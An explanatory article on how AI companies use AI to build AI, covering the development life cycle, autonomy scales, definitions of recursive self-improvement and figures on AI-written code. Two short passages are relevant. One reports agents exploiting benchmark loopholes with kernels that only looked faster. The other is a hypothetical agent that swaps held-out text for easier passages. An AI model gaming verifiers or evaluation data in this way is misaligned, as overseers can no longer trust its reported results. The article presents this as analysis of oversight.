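# AI building AI: human-led, human-AI and AI-only development of AI systems

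## How an AI model is built, and where AI enters the work

AI research automation is the transfer of AI research and engineering tasks from people to AI systems. It is most visible at the companies that build large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These companies use their current models to write training code, run experiments, produce training data and test the next model. A successor is an AI system that an earlier one helped to build. When successors build better successors, the loop is called recursive self-improvement, though some writers use that term only for a loop that needs no human.

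In human-led development, people use software only as a tool. People and AI systems can also share the work, and in principle AI systems could do all of it. Placing a project on this range requires some knowledge of what the work consists of, and there is no settled list of its tasks. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, starts from the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, make sure it does not crash, fix bugs and collect datasets. The two jobs overlap a good deal. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, draws nearly the same distinction between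 engineering and research.

### From research idea to release

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The operations use billions of adjustable numbers called model weights. These start out random, so the output is gibberish until training adjusts them. The trained model consists of a very large file of weights and a modest amount of code to run it.

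Producing that file takes a series of steps called the development life cycle. The steps have a natural order, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in practice they overlap and repeat, and that different developers sometimes handle different steps.

The work begins with an idea for a change that might yield a better model for the same money, such as a new learning rule or a different mix of training text. Researchers used to come up with these ideas by reading papers, arguing with colleagues and designing experiments small enough to afford. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) put the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold, so a fixed level of performance needs roughly a third of the computing power one year later. Some newer estimates they cite are as high as sixfold. They attribute most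 of this improvement to the accumulation of small changes rather than to breakthroughs.

Trying out an idea takes experiment compute, the computing power that a company uses for tests rather than for the final training run. No company has enough of it to test everything at full size. Turing Post's *What is Recursive Self-Improvement?*, drawing on an October 2026 report by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, describes a filter in which ideas pass through experiments that use more and more compute. Some bad ideas still get through, because an improvement on a small model can disappear on a large one, and two changes that each look promising can fail together. If a lab doubles its number of ideas without adding chips, each idea gets half as much compute for testing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation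 that studies the arrival of advanced AI, ranks this dependence on compute-heavy experiments among the strongest objections to runaway AI progress, but argues against it.

The next step is to design the architecture, which sets how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how information passes between them. Anthropic notes that all current frontier models use the Transformer, a 2017 design in which each position in a text can draw directly on other positions. Researchers sketched variants by hand, trained a small version of each and compared their errors.

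Preparing the data takes more work than outsiders tend to expect. Developers collect a huge number of examples from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, balance the topics and languages, and convert everything to a format the model can learn from. Engineers wrote the filtering rules, and data workers labelled examples one at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the initial labelling as heavy human labour.

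The next step is to write the training code. A frontier model does not fit on a single chip, so the code splits the network and the data across thousands of chips, keeps the chips synchronized, saves progress and recovers when a machine fails. The code relies on kernels, small programs that each run one operation on a graphics processor (GPU). A slow kernel wastes money every time it runs. Engineers once wrote all of this code themselves. Anthropic says that in its early days, from 2021 to 2023, people wrote code and documents on laptops.

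Pretraining is the first large training run, on general data. The network receives a piece of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), then an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct token more likely. The run repeats this over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months. People chose the settings in advance and then mostly monitored the run. They followed the error curve, looked for the cause when the error jumped, and restarted the run after a crash.

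A pretrained model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour, and it has two common forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. At first, people wrote the example answers and ranked the outputs by hand.

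Developers test the model during and after post-training. Benchmarks use a fixed set of problems and a fixed scoring method; other tests check for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour. Staff wrote the questions, graded the answers that a simple program could not, and spent hours trying to provoke the model into misbehaving.

Release involves deciding whether to offer the model and to whom, along with engineering to make it cheaper to run, such as quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Managers made the decision, engineers did the technical work, and both dealt with the problems users found. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use a new model internally for AI research before releasing it to the public, so it may already be helping to develop its successor when outsiders first try it.

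### Agents, scaffolds and verifiers

A model by itself only produces output from input. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and continue. If a training program crashes, a chatbot can suggest a cause, while an agent can open the files, change a line, run the program, read the new error message and try again, perhaps forty times, while the engineer is away.

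A scaffold is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code that turns a model into an agent. An engineer can change the scaffold without retraining the model, and two agents with the same weights but different scaffolds can differ widely in what they get done.

An agent that makes repeated attempts at a task needs a way to tell whether each attempt is better than the last. It can use a verifier, which is anything that scores an output without a person, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model. Anthropic runs a small exercise of this kind each time it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. People set the goal and the measure of success beforehand, and Claude then repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code without them.

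Much of AI development can't be scored by a simple measurement such as running time. For those parts, companies use a second language model as the grader, a technique known as "LLM-as-a-judge". Toner and colleagues report its use at massive scale to filter training data, to grade solutions and in safety training, all of which would once have needed human judgement.

Verifiers can also be faulty, and an agent that optimises against a faulty one will find the fault. Turing Post reports that Recursive, a company that builds automated research systems, set its system to speed up GPU kernels. Some candidate kernels only looked faster because they exploited loopholes in the benchmark, so the loop had to include strict correctness checks. This risk partly explains why automation has come first to training speed and chip efficiency, where scores are easy to compute and fairly hard to fake.

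### Three changes that all go by the name of self-improvement

Headlines about self-improving AI can refer to changing the scaffold, training the same model further, or building a new model. These differ greatly in cost and in what they imply.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, changed its scaffold, the software around its language model. It kept a growing collection of coding agents that rewrote their own code, and it tested the new versions. According to Turing Post, the agents more than doubled their performance on SWE-bench, which provides a real codebase and a bug report, then runs the project's own tests on the proposed fix. The language model stayed the same, so all of the gain came from changes to the scaffold, which an engineer could copy or undo in minutes.

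Retraining changes a model's weights, and a model can help with its own retraining. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta gave an early demonstration of this in 2024 with "self-rewarding language models". Their model wrote several answers to each prompt and graded them itself, and training then pushed it towards the answers with higher grades. The improved model repeated the process after each round, and it got better at both following instructions and grading. Its architecture and pretraining still came from people.

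Building a successor means making a different model, with its own weights. Recursive launched one, named Flint, in October 2026. The company says its research system, the Eureka Machine, contributed to Flint's architecture, training recipes, quantization and the kernels that run it. The only evidence of how large that contribution was comes from the company itself. Recursive has not yet used Flint to improve the Eureka Machine, which it describes as its next goal. Whether gains of this kind feed back from one generation to the next is a separate question.

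Turing Post reserves "true" recursive self-improvement for changes to the model-building process itself, and classes most current self-improving agents as better workflows. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, draws a further distinction within successor-building, between AI that is an ingredient in better AI and AI that plans and carries out the development of its own successor. The first follows the normal pattern in the history of technology, as when smiths used iron tools to make more iron and railways carried the material for new track. The second would be new, and the essay finds almost no evidence of it in what the companies have disclosed. OpenAI has a stake in the matter, but the distinction holds regardless of who draws it. Recursive's description of Flint shows that AI can be a substantial ingredient in better AI, but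 not that an AI system decided to build Flint.

### From Good's machine to agents that run code

The idea of machines building machines is older than any of these systems. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another at least as complex as itself. In the mid-1960s the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined such a machine as one that could outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. In the resulting "intelligence explosion", Good wrote, "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it stayed under their control.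 His conclusion follows almost directly from his definition, but how long each round of design would take and what resources it would use are empirical questions.

The first programs to design parts of AI systems were much more limited. In the 2010s, researchers developed automated machine learning (AutoML), which searched for good training settings and, in neural architecture search, for good network layouts. A person defined the options and how to score them. The program then trained many candidates and kept the best. It could search a large set of options quickly, but it could not add new ones, read a paper or fix a bug.

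From 2023 to 2025, which Anthropic calls its chatbot period, its staff asked language models for short snippets of code and copied the output into their text editors. During that period, the research institute Epoch AI spoke to AI researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. All of them expected automation over the next five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, and much less on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Some thought even this might stall, because researchers need to know their own code closely and agents that run experiments use a lot of computing power.

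Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. Over that year, the model began to run code instead of only suggesting it, so people no longer had to copy every snippet from the chat window to the editor and every error message back. Agents went on to edit whole files, and by mid-2026 they could delegate hours of work to other agents.

The researchers' other expectation, that people would still come up with the hypotheses, has proved less accurate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, described current practice in its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026. AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

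## How to tell human-led, human-AI and AI-only development apart

Observers describe the present division of work between people and AI in opposite ways. Some see the beginning of the feedback loop that Good described, Toner and colleagues note, and others see fairly mundane tools inside a process that people drive. Four questions make it easier to say which description fits a particular piece of work:

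- Who sets the objective?
- Who chooses the method?
- Who does the work?
- Who judges the result and approves the next step?

Development is human-led if the answer is "people" every time and software is only a tool. It is AI-only if the answer is "AI systems" every time and no person has to step in between one model and the next. Any other set of answers makes it human-AI.

The questions follow the order in which an improvement happens. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) divides the process into much the same steps: diagnose a weakness and define what a change should achieve, generate candidate changes, evaluate them, and build the accepted ones into the system. That scheme describes a system that performs every step itself, but in practice humans and AI systems often divide the steps between them, so the test covers each step separately.

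Whoever decides which problem to work on next, round after round, sets the objective. A single instruction such as "build better AI" doesn't settle this, because a person always starts the process. Human approval matters when the process waits for it. An engineer who must sign off on a change before it enters the next model is still part of the development loop. If changes enter automatically unless someone objects, the loop runs without people, even though they could stop it.

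### One speed-up, done three ways

In a hypothetical case, a team trains a small language model every week on a machine with eight GPUs. Training takes 20 hours and ends when the model's prediction error on held-out text falls to a fixed value. The improvement would be to reach the same error in fewer hours.

In the human-led version, an engineer decides the problem is worth two weeks of her time. She measures how long each part of training takes, finds that the chips often wait for data, rewrites the loading code and runs a one-hour trial. She gets through one or two ideas a day. After two weeks, training takes 15 hours. The slowest step is her thinking, coding and reading of results, and the machine is idle most nights. She is likely to introduce ordinary bugs and to miss good ideas because she has no time to try them. She can explain every change because she had a reason for making it.

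In a human-AI version, she writes down the goal and the permitted changes on Friday evening, and an agent works until Monday morning. It has time for about sixty one-hour trials, each of which can build on earlier results. The agent reports six changes that together bring training down to 11 hours, and she spends Monday checking them. One replaces part of the held-back text with easier passages, so the model reaches the target error sooner without learning any faster. Another speeds up the first hour of training but slows down the rest. She keeps the other four, and training takes 13 hours. She can explain the goal and the four changes she kept, but she depends on the agent's log to explain why it tried these ideas and dropped others.

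In the AI-only version, a system that manages model development concludes from its own records that this model costs too much to train, and it starts the trials without anyone asking for a faster run. It accepts all six changes, writes them into the recipe for the next model and moves on to another problem. If it has missed the easier test text, every later trial uses that text too, and later changes look better than they are. The only explanation is in the logs and in whatever account the system gives when asked. Real agents have shown weaknesses of this kind. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test in which agents kept pursuing dead ends and largely failed to act on critical reviews of their own drafts.

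The trials take about 60 hours and the engineer's review takes eight, so removing her ends the round only about 12 percent sooner. If ten agents on ten machines each work on a different problem, all the trials still end on Monday morning, but ten reviews of a day each take her two working weeks. Her review is then by far the slowest step, and a company in a hurry has a reason to let results through unread.

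### Four scales for a very wide middle

Human-AI development covers both an engineer who accepts one line of AI-written code and an engineer who approves a month of unsupervised agent work. It also includes OpenAI's use of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, goes further by generating ideas for data, architectures and learning algorithms, testing them and using the results to choose what to try next. But people always propose the initial purpose and the core ideas, one of its researchers says in New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*.

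A category this wide needs subdivisions, and several groups have proposed some. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open 7-billion-parameter language model from two institutes in Zhongguancun, Beijing, uses five levels:

- **L1:** people direct and carry out the work, and AI helps with single steps.
- **L2:** AI executes procedures that people specified.
- **L3:** AI adapts and manages routine work, and people approve the consequential decisions.
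- **L4:** AI plans, executes and repeats the work independently, within objectives and limits that people set.
- **L5:** AI also identifies the research objectives and coordinates the stages of development, without routine human direction.

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation across the sciences, starts one step lower, with research that people do alone (L0). At L1, AI gives limited help. At L2, it carries out substantial parts of the research, but people verify the output. At L3, AI leads and people handle the exceptions. At L4, ordinary progress no longer requires people. Automating more steps doesn't move a system from L2 to L3 if a person must still check the outcome. The survey therefore places The AI Scientist, a system that runs from an idea to a finished manuscript, at L2, because researchers still have to decide whether its results are valid and new.

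The third scale comes from *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a roadmap by 35 Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It appeared in September 2026 and, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, has not been peer reviewed. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes its five levels. At Level 1, an AI system carries out improvements that engineers designed. At Level 2, it chooses how to improve itself. At Level 3, it works out what new information or experience it needs, and at Level 4, it adapts after deployment. At Level 5, it keeps refining the methods of improvement themselves. The roadmap gives no timetable.

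RAND, an American policy research organisation, published the fourth classification in October 2026. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) introduces a taxonomy of activity relevant to recursive self-improvement. Its main finding about current systems depends on two abilities, setting a research agenda and designing a successor, which can be compared with the levels of the other scales. None of the four sources uses the three modes, so the table places each scale according to what its definitions require.

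| Source | What it classifies | Human-led | Human-AI | AI-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ZGCM-1* | Single tasks in AI development | No level; L1 already includes AI help | L1 to L4 | L5, if the process waits for no one's approval |
| *AutoResearch AI* | Whole research workflows, in any science | L0 | L1 to L3 | L4 |
| Chinese roadmap | AI control over the improvement process | No level | Levels 1 to 4, and Level 5 while people keep the objectives or the final approval | Level 5, once people have given up both |
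| Sarma and colleagues | Activity relevant to recursive self-improvement | Not part of the finding | AI automates significant parts of AI research, as it does now | AI sets its own agenda and designs its successor; no disclosed case |

The same level number means different things on different scales. "Level 4" can describe an agent that runs experiments towards a goal somebody gave it, a research programme that needs no human involvement, or a model that adapts to its users after release. Readers therefore learn little from a company's claim to have reached a level unless the company names the scale.

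People can still direct AI development at Level 5, the top level of the Chinese roadmap. The roadmap lets them set objectives, protect the tests, grant access to resources and veto releases, so a program that rewrites its own improvement procedure can qualify for Level 5 while an engineer still decides what it is for. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) reports that the researchers sorted 491 existing papers and put 75.4 percent at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9 percent, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. Those 29 papers don't necessarily show that AI-only development is already under way.

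A high autonomy level also doesn't mean that the successor is better. The roadmap separates structural recursion from effective recursion, which roughly means having a loop versus gaining something from it. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proposes recording the successor's quality separately from the autonomy level. To test whether a system has become better at improving agents, it suggests giving the old and new versions the same starting agents and budget. It also suggests identifying which part of the search or scoring stayed fixed throughout, since people may have designed that part.

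AI companies' safety policies use different criteria, mostly speed and cost. According to The Rundown AI's summary, fully automated AI research would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. One indicator is sustained progress across model generations in a fifth of the time equivalent work took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is the ability to replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or a sharp acceleration of progress through automation. Google DeepMind's is the full automation of a team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. A company could meet the acceleration criterion while its staff still chose every objective, so these thresholds can't replace the four questions.

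### How one team rated its own work

Most projects receive one label or none. The ZGCM team instead rated 11 kinds of task separately. Nine core contributors each gave every kind of task a level, using written criteria for each task and level. The team then agreed on one level per task.

| Task | The nine ratings | Agreed level |
|---|---|---|
| Experimentation and monitoring | one L5, seven L4, one L3 | L4 |
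| Deployment engineering | eight L4, one L2 | L4 |
| Model evaluation | seven L4, one L3, one L1 | L3 |
| Operator design (the basic computations that run on the chips) | six L4, three L3 | L3 |
| Resource platform management | six L4, two L3, one L2 | L3 |
| Data acquisition | six L4, two L2, one L1 | L3 |
| Synthetic data generation | one L4, eight L3 | L3 |
| Data cleaning | five L3, four L2 | L3 |
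| Training and inference framework design | five L3, four L2 | L3 |
| Learning algorithm design | two L3, five L2, two L1 | L2 |
| Model architecture design | one L3, six L2, two L1 | L2 |

For experiments, L4 means that an agent receives a research objective and a resource limit, then plans, runs, repairs and analyses a series of experiments without further help. For architecture, L2 means that AI fills in established templates and runs variants that people defined beforehand. *ZGCM-1* reports a case in which agents measured how data moved through the storage cluster and adjusted the training code to match. The team credits the resulting speed-up entirely to autonomous agent work. This case is close to the invented example above, and the task has a clear measure of success.

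The agreed levels are sometimes lower than most contributors' ratings. For model evaluation, operator design, platform management and data acquisition, at least six of the nine contributors chose L4, yet the team settled on L3. The report describes the levels as consensus judgments informed by the ratings and gives no formula. Contributors also sometimes disagreed sharply. One rated model evaluation L1, while seven rated it L4. They may have done different parts of the work or understood "autonomy" differently, but the ratings cannot show which.

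The team stresses that the numbers are opinions from people who built and used the system. They don't measure how often someone had to intervene, or how well or quickly agents did the work. They also come from work on one fairly small model. A failed run costs far less at that size than at the frontier, which may make a team more willing to leave agents alone. Still, the project can show that autonomy varied widely within a single team with shared tools, so one label for the whole project would have hidden that variation. The pattern also fits what OpenAI reports about its own agents, which, according to Help Net Security, contribute to implementation and experiments but rarely do high-level planning.

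### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The disagreement over the term "recursive self-improvement" is largely about which part of this range it should cover. Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, observes that people apply it to everything from AI that makes human researchers more productive to AI that develops itself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others count only a fully autonomous process.

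*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) gives a broad definition, which requires the AI system to participate in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised version for later work and further improvement. This allows any amount of human help. The model itself does not have to change either. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, notes that researchers on software agents now use the term for loops that change only the scaffold. It uses the term the same way, places its own loop at the first three levels of the Chinese roadmap, and does not claim to reach the fifth.

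Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement narrowly, as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI says it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in present systems. The two companies may be describing much the same situation, though a reader comparing their statements could conclude that OpenAI is ahead.

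The best argument for the wide use of the term is that feedback can start while people are still involved. If AI help brings the next model sooner, and that model helps more, development speeds up even though people still make the decisions. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that the work gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI operates much more quickly than people. A definition that requires full autonomy would exclude any acceleration that happens before people stop taking part. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in the same article that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been happening for years, since people already use one generation of models to write code for the next.

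Thickstun's remark also shows the problem with using the term broadly. If copying a few lines from a chatbot in 2023 counts, the term no longer describes anything new. The older literature described something more specific, such as the early AI in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that designs an improved version of itself, a passage quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). People's alarm about the idea comes largely from that picture, and it carries over to much tamer practices when they share the name. Hyperdimensional helps prevent this by distinguishing AI as an ingredient ("weak" recursion) from AI in charge ("strong" recursion). The essay supports laws against putting AI in charge, but warns that vague language could lead to restrictions on ordinary AI-assisted research. It's fair to ask both critics and companies which of the two they mean.

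*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a workable compromise. It allows recursive improvement to run through a mix of people, agents, automatic tests and computers, with no need for one program to rewrite itself. But the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for further improvement, a condition that the loosest usage lacks. More AI participation alone doesn't prove that this is happening. The paper calls the stronger case "autonomous recursive self-improvement" and says that anyone who uses the label should specify how much people are still involved, and where. This is nearly the same information that the four questions ask for, and having it would be more useful than settling which definition is right.

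### Goals, judgement and the top of the range

One objection to claims of AI-only development is that people still choose the AI's tasks. Zitong Yang, who completed a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford University in 2026 and was about to join OpenAI, raised it in the German magazine Der Spiegel (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). Yang expects a truly self-improving system to need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and to break that goal into smaller tasks on its own. Yang says present models can't do this, and people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve.

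He also argues that AI is too poor at judging its own results. According to the article, developers have to check AI-written code line by line because the models too often invent something that doesn't work. If a system can't tell whether its new version is better, the loop may stop after one round. Yang calls verification the real gap on the way to autonomous systems.

His point about goals has weakened somewhat since he made it in June 2026, because AI systems now propose their own ideas in some projects, as the UK AI Security Institute has noted. His point about judgement has more support. The ZGCM team used language models to help write and refine a diagnostic test of 2,503 short problems. *ZGCM-1* reports that refinement by models alone was not enough, because it could repeat earlier assumptions or miss errors that several models shared. Human experts had to settle disagreements and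 approve the important changes. *AutoResearch AI* also finds that, across research in general, search, drafting and coding have been comparatively easy to automate, while validation and the rejection of weak results have been harder.

Not every researcher thinks these limits will last. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia told Der Spiegel that solutions exist for all the obstacles and need only refinement. He gave self-improving AI about a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years and 50 percent within five. Clune has reason to sound confident, since he co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI, but he still placed its arrival in the future.

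In RAND's review, Sarma and colleagues also find that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

News since that October paper has been mostly about speed, which can increase even while people set all the goals. In November, Hyperdimensional reported on a study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Anthropic had also told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatic acceleration through AI.

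Other reports are harder to confirm. According to *2027*, a personal newsletter, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was starting to get onto the "RSI treadmill". He described researchers and models working together on the next models, which is human-AI development. The newsletter also says that OpenAI rated a November model "High" for self-improvement. OpenAI's threshold for fully automated research is "Critical", so that rating wouldn't contradict RAND either.

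RAND's finding offers limited reassurance because it covers only what has been disclosed. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of their research companies have automated, how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how far model improvements come from AI's ideas. A laboratory could therefore let an AI system choose its own research problems for months before anyone outside learned of it.

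## Writing, reviewing and speeding up the code

AI companies have published more about who writes their code than about who sets their research agenda. Coding also suits agents because they can run a program and see within minutes whether it fails.

### From a bug report to a merged change

Suppose a training run crashes and resumes from its last saved copy, but the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, resets to its starting value. An engineer describes the symptom to an agent in two sentences. The codebase may hold millions of lines, far more than the model can read at once, so the agent searches the code for the learning rate and opens the files that seem relevant. It finds that the program saves the weights but not the step count that determines the learning rate.

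The agent writes a short plan to save the step count, load it on restart, and handle older saved copies that lack it. It edits two files and adds a test that stops a tiny training run halfway and resumes it. The new test passes, but an existing test that loads a copy from last year now fails. The error message becomes part of the model's input, so the model can correct the loading code and run the tests again. An agent can recover from a wrong first attempt this way as long as the error message points to the cause.

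When every test passes, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed change with a description and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. Reviewers can comment, ask for corrections or approve it. An approved change merges into the shared codebase, and the next training run uses it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge.

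In Anthropic's own example, Claude started with less information. A routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time and traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. Companies tend to publish their best cases, so totals and success rates are more informative than any single example.

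### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic attributed more than 80 percent of its merged code to Claude in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's launch in February 2025. The figure covers lines that reach production. Anthropic considers it conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's lines and the remaining code includes automatically generated files that no person wrote. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but their estimates also include scripts and experimental code. In both counts, an engineer usually decided what Claude's code was for and reviewed it.

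In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported in *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) that 75 percent of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50 percent the previous autumn. He didn't define the measure. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the share at 25 percent in 2024.

An older Google definition shows how much the share of code credited to AI depends on the method of measurement. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* measured code completion, where the editor suggests how a line might continue. It divided the characters that engineers accepted from AI by the total they accepted or typed, excluding pasted text. An engineer who accepts 600 characters, types 200 and pastes 5,000 from an old file would score 75 percent, although AI supplied only about a tenth of the text.

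OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a share similar to Anthropic's in April 2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, but his figure includes code that the models co-wrote with people. Two other studies count whole pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized business software company that gives its engineers unlimited use of AI coding tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers.

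| Where | AI's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | over 80% | Lines merged to production that the company's records attribute to Claude |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | "New code"; Pichai gives no unit |
| The company in He and colleagues, April 2026 | about 90% | Pull requests that the company labels as AI-created |
| Public code of 224 organisations, end of the study | 17% | Pull requests with traceable AI use |

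The 17 percent figure is compatible with the higher ones because it misses any AI use that left no trace, and companies may well work differently on code they keep private. But it is the only one of the four figures that outsiders could check by counting again.

Anthropic also reports that the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started to run code, and rose more steeply in 2026 as agents worked for longer without help. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as many lines per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since more code does not mean proportionally more progress. For example, an agent that writes forty lines where a person would have written ten quadruples the count while doing the same work.

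Some of the extra code does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so it benefited from the fixes but didn't save four years of salary.

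### How often the agent succeeds

Anthropic also scores Claude Code sessions, because the amount of code written doesn't show whether it works. It sorts tasks into four groups, from trivial to open-ended. Open-ended tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. A second Claude model counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction.

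On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. According to values that *RSI Is the New AGI* takes from Anthropic's chart, success rose between September 2025 and May 2026 from under 80 to about 90 percent on trivial tasks, from 65 to 90 percent on routine ones, and from under 40 to over 80 percent on substantial ones. The most open-ended tasks started below 20 percent, so most of the gap between easy and hard tasks closed in those eight months.

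The judge comes from the same family of models as the agent and may miss the same mistakes. A session without corrections can mean that the user didn't check the result carefully, and a bug that appears three weeks later may not affect the score. Engineers choose which problems to hand over, and Anthropic notes that changes in workload can move the rates in the short term. The rise is therefore better evidence than the 76 percent figure, provided the judge and the mix of tasks stayed roughly the same.

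Working code can also be hard for the next engineer to understand. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though the company says its staff don't all agree. They were judging a product their employer sells, but many of them also have to maintain the code.

Anthropic tested its automated reviewer retrospectively and found that a Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, before they reached users. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer can help even where the human work is good. Anthropic doesn't give the number of false alarms, which matters because engineers have to spend time dismissing each one. It is harder to say whether AI review is also an adequate safeguard when AI writes most of the code.

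### AlphaEvolve's search for faster code

Some engineering has a goal that a number can express, such as producing the same output in less time. An agent can then try hundreds of versions instead of stopping at the first one that works. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent for problems of this kind. A person first supplies a description of the problem, a simple program to start from and an evaluator, the verifier that scores each candidate. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

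1. It selects some of the better programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Language models propose changes to the code. The 2025 version used a fast Gemini model to try many ideas and a stronger one for more considered suggestions.
3. The system compiles and runs the new programs.
4. The evaluator checks and scores them.
5. The best correct programs enter the database, and the next round starts from there.

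*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model as the source of mutations. Keeping only the best program would be risky, because it might not improve further, while a slightly slower one could still improve a lot. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two remedies, which are to let several separate populations evolve side by side or to keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. Only the programs improve during a search, because the language models that propose the changes keep the same weights.

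Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel used to train Gemini, its family of language models. The kernel multiplies large matrices (grids of numbers) by dividing them into smaller blocks, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them. This made the kernel 23 percent faster but cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 percent.

The difference follows from Amdahl's law, which gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If a part takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of the old one. With *s* at 1.23 and a new total of 0.99, *p* is about 0.05. The kernel therefore seems to have taken up about 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that much. To shorten training substantially, AlphaEvolve would have to speed up many parts of the code.

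A one percent gain is still useful on training runs that occupy thousands of chips for months. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve's search also replaced weeks of expert work with days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel in Transformer models, by up to 32.5 percent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

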